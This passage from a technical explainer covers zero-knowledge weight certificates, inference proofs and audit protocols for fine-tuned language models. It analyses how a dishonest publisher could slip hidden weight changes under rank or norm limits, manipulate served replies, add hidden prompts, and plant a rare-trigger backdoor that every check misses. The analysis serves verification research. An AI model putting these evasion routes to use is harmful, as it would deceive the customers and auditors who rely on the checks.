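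The same training run could therefore pass a sparsity check in BF16 and fail it in 32-bit numbers. Even in BF16, the limit on changed weights would have to be high. With a stricter test for equality and newer models, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that 36–92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. The smallest share of changed weights was 8.3%, or about 1.4 million per 4,096 by 4,096 block if the changes are spread evenly. A limit that allowed this many would let a dishonest publisher choose any 1.4 million weights in each block and store nearly 3 MB of new values in them.

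Rounding may also partly explain why these drifts have nearly full rank. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2, Altaf found that 52% of the drift's entries were exactly zero and that only 3% of its singular values were larger than rounding alone could produce.

### The GPT-2 example

The revised paper by Shang and colleagues applies a policy to a fine-tuned GPT-2. The drift in the attention matrices has rank 8, so the model passes with a rank limit of 8 and fails with a limit of 4. This confirms that the test works as intended, but it doesn't show how often honest models pass, because the researchers knew the adapter's rank when they set the limit.

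The feedforward matrices' drifts have norms between 0.3 and 2.9, against a limit of 3.0. If Shang and colleagues trained only the attention adapters, these drifts should be exactly zero, because LoRA freezes everything else. In the adapter run in *What Broke & Why*, for instance, the embeddings, output layer and normalisation layers did not change. Shang and colleagues do not explain why the feedforward matrices' drifts are not zero.

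A change of number format could account for only the smallest of these drifts. Saving a matrix in BF16 changes it by about 0.15% of its norm. A GPT-2 feedforward matrix has 768 by 3,072 entries, so this rounding would cause a drift of 0.3 if the weights were typically about 0.13 in size, which is plausible. A drift of 2.9 would require weights of about 1.2, roughly ten times the size of GPT-2's. The researchers may have trained the feedforward layers along with the adapters, or generated the drift artificially to fit under the limit.

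If the policy is meant to allow only attention adapters, the feedforward limit should be zero, which would also be easier to check. In the April version, the provider commits to each block separately, so the publisher can reuse the provider's commitment for every frozen block. The verifier then only has to confirm that the two strings match.

If the limit is 3.0 and honest training changed a matrix by a norm of 0.3, the publisher can add a hidden change with a norm of 2.98, about ten times as large, and stay within the limit. This works if the hidden change is at right angles to the honest one, because the squares of the two norms then add up to the square of the total.

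The publisher can also concentrate the allowed drift in fewer directions than ordinary training does. In Altaf's instruction-tuned model, the strongest direction held an average of 4.2% of the drift's squared norm. A drift of Frobenius norm 3.0 with that share could multiply a vector's length by at most about 0.6, whereas a rank-1 drift of the same norm could multiply it by 3.0. A limit on the Frobenius norm does not distinguish between the two drifts.

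### Setting a norm limit from honest runs

Shang and Chen advise running the intended fine-tuning several times, measuring the norm of the drift in each block, and setting ε to two to three times the typical value. The right multiple depends on how much honest runs vary and on how many blocks have to pass.

Now suppose the policy allows training GPT-2's 24 feedforward matrices. Assume the norm of the honest drift in each matrix follows a log-normal distribution, with a typical value of 1 and about two thirds of runs within a factor of 1.5 of it. The last column gives the largest drift a publisher could add at right angles to a typical honest drift.

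| Limit ε | A given matrix fails | At least one of 24 fails | Room for hidden drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | 66% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| 3.9 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 3.8 |

The third column assumes that the matrices vary independently. In practice, a higher learning rate or longer training increases the drift in all of them together, so the share of honest models that fail should be between the second and third columns. At a limit of 2, that could be from one model in 23 to two in three. Reducing the failure rate to about 1% in the worst case requires a limit loose enough to allow a hidden change almost four times the size of the honest one in every matrix.

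A verifier cannot confirm such low rates from a few runs. If it sets the limit at the largest norm in 20 comparable runs, the next honest run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it in any given matrix. Reaching 0.04% this way would take about 2,500 runs. With fewer runs, the verifier has to assume a shape for the distribution, as in the table, and the result depends heavily on the largest drifts, for which it has the least data. Published measurements are of limited help because a policy with a limit for each block rejects a model for its worst matrix, while researchers usually report averages over matrices. Altaf does this, as does *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies rank-16 adapters.

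Honest publishers' models also vary more than repeated runs of one procedure. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) found that adapters trained on fewer examples had larger norms. A verifier that calibrated its limit on a large dataset could therefore reject honest customers with small ones. Differences between training methods matter even more. If a policy allowed OLMo 2 twice the drift of its supervised stage, the limit would be about 20% of the base weights, at least 40 times the drift of its reinforcement learning stage.

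Shang and Chen also suggest estimating the expected norm from the training settings. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, Adam, the usual optimiser, typically changes a weight by about the learning rate at each step. Over 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight that always moves in the same direction changes by 0.0012. The drift of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has norm 4.9 if every weight does this, but only about 0.25 if the steps point in random directions. An estimate from the settings alone can therefore be off by a factor of 20.

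A model can also fail because the parties have different base models in mind. Altaf found a cosine of 0.00 between the weights of the supervised version of OLMo 2 1B and those of the main release of its supposed base model. For weights of equal norm, that means a drift of 141%. The supervised model closely matched a different checkpoint, which the developers had published separately, from the end of a late stage of the base model's training. If C0 had stood for the main release, an honest publisher's model would have failed every sensible limit.

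The prototypes provide no realistic false-rejection rate. In the April version, Shang and Chen say they evaluate correctness under benign fine-tuning but give no rate. In the revision, Shang and colleagues report no false rejections, but they tested only updates they had constructed to comply.

A limit loose enough for honestly fine-tuned models to meet may also allow drastic changes. Altaf added random drift to the Qwen3-0.6B base model, matching the norm of its real post-training drift in every attention and feedforward matrix. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real drift turns the same base model into a working assistant that scores 64.5%.

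### Which methods each bound excludes, and who sets the numbers

The table shows how common methods would fare under three example policies, each applied to every matrix that the publisher trains.

| Training method | Rank at most 8 | At most 1% of entries changed | Norm at most 1% of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter, unmerged | passes | fails | usually passes |
| Rank-8 adapter, merged in BF16 | usually fails | usually fails | usually passes |
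| Supervised training of all weights | fails | fails | often fails |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | fails | fails | usually passes |

The merged adapter fails the rank test because of rounding. Prefix tuning suits a sparsity bound, but a 20-token prefix can change 20 rows of the embedding table and produce a drift of rank 20, which would exceed a rank limit of 8.

For adapters, Shang and Chen recommend setting the sparsity limit k to the total number of weights in the adapted matrices, plus a small margin. Any change confined to those matrices meets this limit. If the limit applies to the whole model, it also allows changes elsewhere. For example, GPT-2's 48 attention matrices contain 28.3 million weights, so a publisher could leave them unchanged and change half of the feedforward weights instead.

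When the training method is unknown, they suggest doubling the expected rank. A merged adapter would still fail, and a dishonest publisher could change every matrix in eight extra directions.

The verifier has to set these numbers, and Shang and Chen recommend that the parties agree on them before fine-tuning begins. Some can come from a contract, without reference runs. For example, a licence for rank-8 adapters sets the rank bound at 8.

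Norm limits require reference runs, which are often hard for the verifier to do because it may not have the base weights and usually lacks the publisher's training data. The publisher has both, but it could inflate the measured drift by training longer or at a higher learning rate. The base model's provider is better placed to do the runs, since it could fine-tune the model with standard methods on public datasets of several sizes. It could then publish the range of drift for each matrix and method, relative to the matrix's norm. A regulator or customer would still have to decide how many honestly trained models it is willing to reject.

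## Linking the certificate to the model in use, and to other proofs

A weight certificate covers the weights behind the commitment C*, but a customer who queries the publisher's server receives only text. To know that the text came from the certified weights, the customer needs a proof of inference, which shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input.

### From a commitment to an answer

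For the firm with the rank-8 licence, the full sequence would be:

1. The firm publishes C* and its weight certificate.
2. The auditor checks the certificate, signs C* and enters it in a public registry.
3. A customer sends a prompt, along with a random number of its own.
4. The server returns a reply, with a proof that the weights behind C* produced it.
5. The customer checks the proof and confirms that it refers to the C* in the registry.

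The registry has to be public because a firm that sent each customer a separate commitment could serve each of them a different model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model uniformity" for the property that everyone gets the same model.

The details of step 4 determine how a server can still cheat. In Sable, the public statement contains the commitment, the prompt, the reply, the decoding settings and the customer's random number. Solberg derives the seed for the model's random word choices from a hash of all of these except the reply. The server therefore cannot generate several replies and choose which to send, although it could refuse to answer until a customer's number gives a favorable seed. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. The statement also includes the rule for when a reply ends. Without that rule, the beginning of a valid reply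 would also be valid, and a server could cut off a warning in the last sentence.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per request. A publisher could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of replies. Proving 1% of them would raise its computing costs by about half.

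For sampling to work, the server must sign every reply before it learns which ones the customer or auditor will pick. Sable's computation is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so the server can construct the proof later. If the server uses another model for 500 replies and the auditor checks 1% of all replies, there is a 0.7% chance that none of the 500 is checked. If it uses another model for only one reply, the substitution goes undetected 99% of the time. Sampling therefore deters a publisher that routinely serves a cheaper model, but not one that wants to manipulate a single important answer.

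A missing proof has to count as a violation, or the server would withhold the proofs it cannot produce. This rule can be unfair to an honest server, because Sable's integer arithmetic is undefined for inputs that push a value out of range. The customer can confirm that this happened by repeating the calculation, but only if the model is open rather than secret.

Sable's proofs would eventually expose secret weights, so the firm would need a system that hides them, such as FlashProve. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the model's most likely continuation of a window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion. FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when a reply has been cut short. Its hiding commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs, after which the publisher needs a new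 one. For the certificate to carry over, the publisher must prove that the new commitment contains the same weights.

### The certified weights and the served weights

An inference proof may cover different weights from the ones the publisher certified. Solberg converts each model to 8-bit integers before serving it, which changes its predictions. On a standard text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the BF16 original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Customers use the converted model, so the certificate has to cover it.

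The conversion affects the three standard bounds differently. It first multiplies the weight matrices by a random rotation. In exact arithmetic, this leaves their Frobenius norm and rank unchanged, but it spreads a change to one weight across a whole row or column, so a model that meets a sparsity bound before the rotation can violate it afterwards. The conversion also merges the normalisation layers' learned scale factors into the matrices that follow them, which changes norms. Finally, it rounds the weights, which is enough to break an exact rank bound.

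Rounding to 8 bits can also enlarge a small drift. Suppose the weights are typically 0.02 in size, reinforcement learning has moved each by 0.00002, and the 8-bit values are 0.001 apart. After rounding, about 2% of the weights move to the next value, a change 50 times as large as the original, and the norm of the drift becomes about seven times as large.

The publisher should therefore certify the original weights and prove once per release that it converted them correctly. Solberg's conversion program is deterministic, so such a proof is possible in principle. The simplest approach is to build the weight certificate, the conversion proof and the inference proofs in the same proof system. If the certificate used a KZG commitment, which works modulo a 255-bit prime, and the inference proofs used Sable's 31-bit prime, the publisher could not link the two just by comparing random weighted sums.

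### Why an inference proof may need a weight bound

Sable's prime p is 2,130,706,433. Each layer adds up at most 32,768 products of two integers between −127 and 127, so the total stays below 2^29 and cannot wrap around modulo p. If the server has committed to larger weights, the total can wrap around. Suppose one weight is (p + 1)/2, or 1,065,353,217. Multiplying it by an input of 2 gives p + 1, which equals 1 modulo p. The weight acts as ½ for this input, which no permitted weight could do, but the verifier's equation still holds.

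Solberg's soundness theorem therefore assumes that all committed weights are in range. Anyone can confirm this for an open model by recomputing the commitment from the published weights. For a secret model, Solberg proposes a one-time range proof for each release, which is itself a weight certificate with an absolute limit of 127 on the maximum norm. Sable handles about 1.8 billion table lookups per second, so checking 32 billion weights this way should take about 20 seconds.

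### What the proof of a reply leaves out

Providers usually put a system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's text, and many keep it secret. In Sable, the customer must see the entire input, including any system prompt. If the provider hides text at the start of the input, the proof is for a different statement, and the customer rejects it.

Hidden instructions can change a model's behaviour as much as some kinds of fine-tuning do, without changing its weights. A publisher with a zero-drift certificate can therefore still instruct the model to recommend the publisher's products. A written instruction of 20 tokens changes no weights, though a policy might count a trained prefix of the same length as 81,920 changed weights.

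Song (2026) tries to include hidden prompts and hidden reasoning in the proved statement without revealing them. One version of the system, *FlashProve-Next*, proves a computation by a 600-million-parameter model in 450 seconds of GPU time, and a customer can check the 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet shown that this version is zero-knowledge. Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the server used some fixed hidden prompt, unless the publisher also proved something about the prompt's contents.

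Retrieved documents and tool results, such as web search results, also enter the model as text. An inference proof covers how the model responded to that text, but not where the text came from or whether it is true. If the model's reply triggers a payment, the proof does not cover the software that makes the payment.

When the publisher updates the model, the new version needs a new commitment, certificate and registry entry. The registry also has to mark old entries as withdrawn, or a server could keep proving that its answers come from a version later found to have a dangerous flaw. These steps don't help if the base model already contained a backdoor.

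### Behavioural certificates for single inputs

An inference proof shows which model gave an answer, but not whether the answer is good. Zhong and colleagues' system PANDA proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a stated one. For a classifier with no hidden layers, checking this takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose one class's score exceeds another's by 3x₁ − 2x₂, which is 1 at the input (1, 1). If each input number may change by up to 0.1, the lead falls by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so the answer cannot change.

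Hidden layers complicate this because their activation functions are nonlinear. PANDA uses an existing method, CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of values it can receive. This gives the lead a lower limit that is again a weighted sum of the inputs. The publisher searches for good lines outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines are valid, which saves much of the proving work. The limit can be lower than the lead's true minimum, so PANDA may fail to certify a model that is robust.

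The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested have 2.9 million parameters. On one processor core, proving robustness at one input took 226 seconds with ReLU activations and about 330 seconds with smoother ones. Verification took 10 to 14 seconds.

Yadav and colleagues prove a form of fairness. Their system gives each customer a number ε. If the customer's other details change by a total distance of less than ε, the decision stays the same whatever the value of a sensitive feature such as gender. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and acts as a linear function in each one. The prover starts in the customer's region and moves outwards, boundary by boundary, until it reaches the nearest one where the decision changes. It repeats the search for every value of the sensitive feature and reports the smallest distance as ε. To simplify the proof, it measures the distance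 to the flat surface that contains each boundary, which can only make ε too small.

The measure separated models well in tests. On a credit dataset, ε averaged 9.64 for a model that Yadav and colleagues had regularised to discourage overfitting, and 0.33 for one they had not. But the networks had only two hidden layers of two to eight neurons, and the preparatory work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A certificate for a loan applicant in one dataset took 1.17 minutes to generate and was 43.5 KB. It includes a proof of the decision, so the applicant learns that the committed model made the decision and how fair the model is in that case. Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA on one of these small networks and needed about half the proving time, but their proof was larger and slower to check.

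Certificates for single inputs give strong guarantees, but they cover very little of a model's behavior. An auditor of a language model usually wants to know how it performs across a population of questions, which requires a test.

### Tests on fresh data

In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses a measure, such as average prediction error, and an acceptable range. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the publisher has committed to its weights. The publisher then proves the committed model's score on those texts. The measure could also be the gap between two groups, a safety score, or the improvement over a committed reference model, which would suit a fine-tuned model. Although the name stands for a proof of training, the system does not prove how the model was trained.

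The order of these steps is essential, because passing an audit on data the publisher already knew need not predict how the model behaves once deployed. Luck and colleagues turn this requirement into a formal definition. It involves three conditions on a model:

| Condition | Example for accuracy |
|---|---|
| F, what the auditor wants | the error rate on the whole population is at most t |
| f, what the publisher proves | the error rate on a sample of n cases is at most t + δ |
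| F̃, what the auditor may conclude | the error rate on the whole population is at most t + 2δ |

A certification protocol meets the definition if a model that satisfies F almost always passes and a model that violates F̃ almost always fails, whatever its publisher does. The commitment must also be binding, and the proof must reveal nothing else about the model. Luck and colleagues prove that committing to the model, then sampling, then proving meets these requirements. The sample is independent of the model because the model was fixed first, so ordinary statistics apply.

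With 10,000 cases and δ = 2%, both kinds of error have a probability below 0.1%. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, a model with that rate passes almost every time, and any model that passes will almost certainly have a rate of at most 9%. Halving δ to 1% requires 40,000 cases.

As with the projection test, an error probability of 0.1% is too high if the publisher can retry in private. The publisher could do this if a hash of the commitment picked the cases from a public pool, and reducing the error probability to 2^−128 would then take about 112,000 cases at δ = 2%. A live auditor prevents private retries, provided that auditors tell each other about failed attempts. But the publisher will then have seen the sample, so the next release needs a new one.

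For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. These are not timings of complete proofs. The main operations were timed separately on artificial data and the times added together. At the speed given for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a test of 10,000 questions with 100 tokens each would take about a day to prove. At the speed Solberg measured for four sequences of 4,096 tokens, the same test of a 32-billion-parameter model would take a little over four hours on one GPU, but the proof would not hide the weights.

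A weight certificate needs no test data, so leaked data cannot make it outdated. It covers all the weights rather than a sample of cases, but it is not evidence about any output.

### Proofs of the training procedure

A publisher can also prove how it produced the weights. In *VeriLoRA*, the publisher proves every step of LoRA training, including the model's output for each training example, the gradients and the resulting update to the adapter. The verifier then gets a rank bound without a separate proof, because the shapes of the adapter matrices limit the rank of their product.

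This evidence is slow to produce. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step with a single training example takes 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 GPU, and checking the proof takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another 156 to 554 seconds. *VeriLoRA* describes the proofs as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, but in its figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, a step takes 122 seconds with a proof and 0.89 seconds without one, a factor of 137. At those speeds, 1,000 steps would take 34 hours with proofs and 15 minutes without them.

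The verifier also has to know where the training started. *VeriLoRA* treats the initial adapter as secret. Unless the publisher proves that this adapter was random or zero, the publisher could start from a harmful adapter trained elsewhere and then prove one harmless step.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model and adds a commitment to the training data. The publisher proves that every batch came from the committed dataset and that the run respected declared quotas, such as a limit on the share of each language. The publisher then combines the proofs of all steps into one. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

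The training proof accepts any update within a stated tolerance of the correct one, to allow for rounding and approximate functions. A dishonest publisher could use this tolerance to push each weight in a chosen direction, by a total of up to 1,000 times the tolerance over 1,000 steps. The publisher also writes the labels that record each example's source and licence, so a proof that the quotas were met is only as reliable as those labels.

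Neither system shows that the training data are harmless, because a training run on poisoned data can still follow the procedure. This gap is serious because, in experiments on emergent misalignment, the training text mattered more than the adapter's rank. A commitment to the dataset would help more if the auditor could read a random sample of it.

### Inspection by a trusted auditor

If the publisher lets auditors see the weights, most of this cryptography is unnecessary. They can measure the drift directly, run any test and study the model's internal activity. Auditors can also investigate anything unexpected, whereas a proof covers only the statement the parties agreed on beforehand.

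Some publishers cannot give an auditor access to their weights. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose model could reveal health records that US privacy law forbids it to disclose. Customers also have to trust the auditor's honesty and competence. Yadav and colleagues add that an ordinary audit does not guarantee that the publisher uses the audited model for everyone. A commitment can solve that last problem. The auditor can check that the weights match C* while it has access to them, then sign the commitment, and customers can then rely on inference proofs.

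| Evidence | What it establishes | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | small changes to one input do not alter the answer | 226–334 s for 2.9 million parameters | 10–14 s |
| Yadav and colleagues | one decision does not depend on a sensitive feature | 1.17 minutes for a network with six hidden neurons | seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | the model's score on a text chosen after the commitment | 131 s for 13 billion parameters | under 0.5 s |
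| *VeriLoRA* | one training step followed the LoRA procedure | 249 s for 13 billion parameters | 3.7 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | a whole run used a committed dataset and declared settings | 17–31 s per step | under 0.2 s |
| Trusted auditor | anything the auditor can measure | the time the tests take | none, but customers must trust the auditor |

The machines and models differ too much for a close comparison of the times. The statements being proved differ even more, so it makes sense to combine several kinds of evidence.

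### A rank bound, a fresh test and inference proofs together

Suppose the firm with the rank-8 licence proves the rank bound for every matrix with an adapter and zero drift for the rest. The auditor then draws 10,000 new questions, and the firm proves its model's score on them. After that, it attaches an inference proof to every reply.

| What the firm might do | What excludes it |
|---|---|
| Retrain whole matrices instead of adding an adapter | the rank bound |
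| Store a file too large for the adapter in the weights | the rank bound, if the policy also fixes the adapter's precision |
| Overstate the model's accuracy | the fresh test, to within four percentage points |
| Serve a cheaper or altered model | the inference proofs |
| Cut replies short, or regenerate them until one suits it | the inference proofs, if they cover stopping and sampling |
| Add hidden instructions | the inference proofs, if the customer sees the whole prompt |
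| Plant a backdoor with a rare trigger inside the rank-8 adapter | nothing |
| Train on data it had no right to use | nothing |

All three parts must refer to the same weights, or the firm could certify one model, test a second and serve a third. The test should also use the converted integer model.

Each part fails to detect the backdoor for a different reason. The backdoor satisfies the rank bound because it fits within the permitted rank. If one question in a billion triggers it, the chance that any of 10,000 random questions does so is 0.001%, and even then it would add only one error to the score. When an attacker uses the trigger, the harmful reply carries a valid inference proof because the certified weights did produce it.

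That last proof still lets a customer who receives a harmful reply show anyone that the certified model produced it, so the firm cannot blame a forgery or another provider. With a proof of the training procedure and access to the data, an auditor might also find where the behaviour came from. The firm could not produce a training proof for an adapter it had edited by hand, provided the proof also covers the adapter's starting values.

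No publisher, platform or regulator appears to use weight certificates in practice yet. Proofs of inference are closer to commercial use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding to sell them. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100 GPU, and its system currently handles at most 16,000 tokens. The system also converts matrix multiplications to integers, so a publisher combining it with a weight certificate would also have to prove that it had converted the certified weights correctly.
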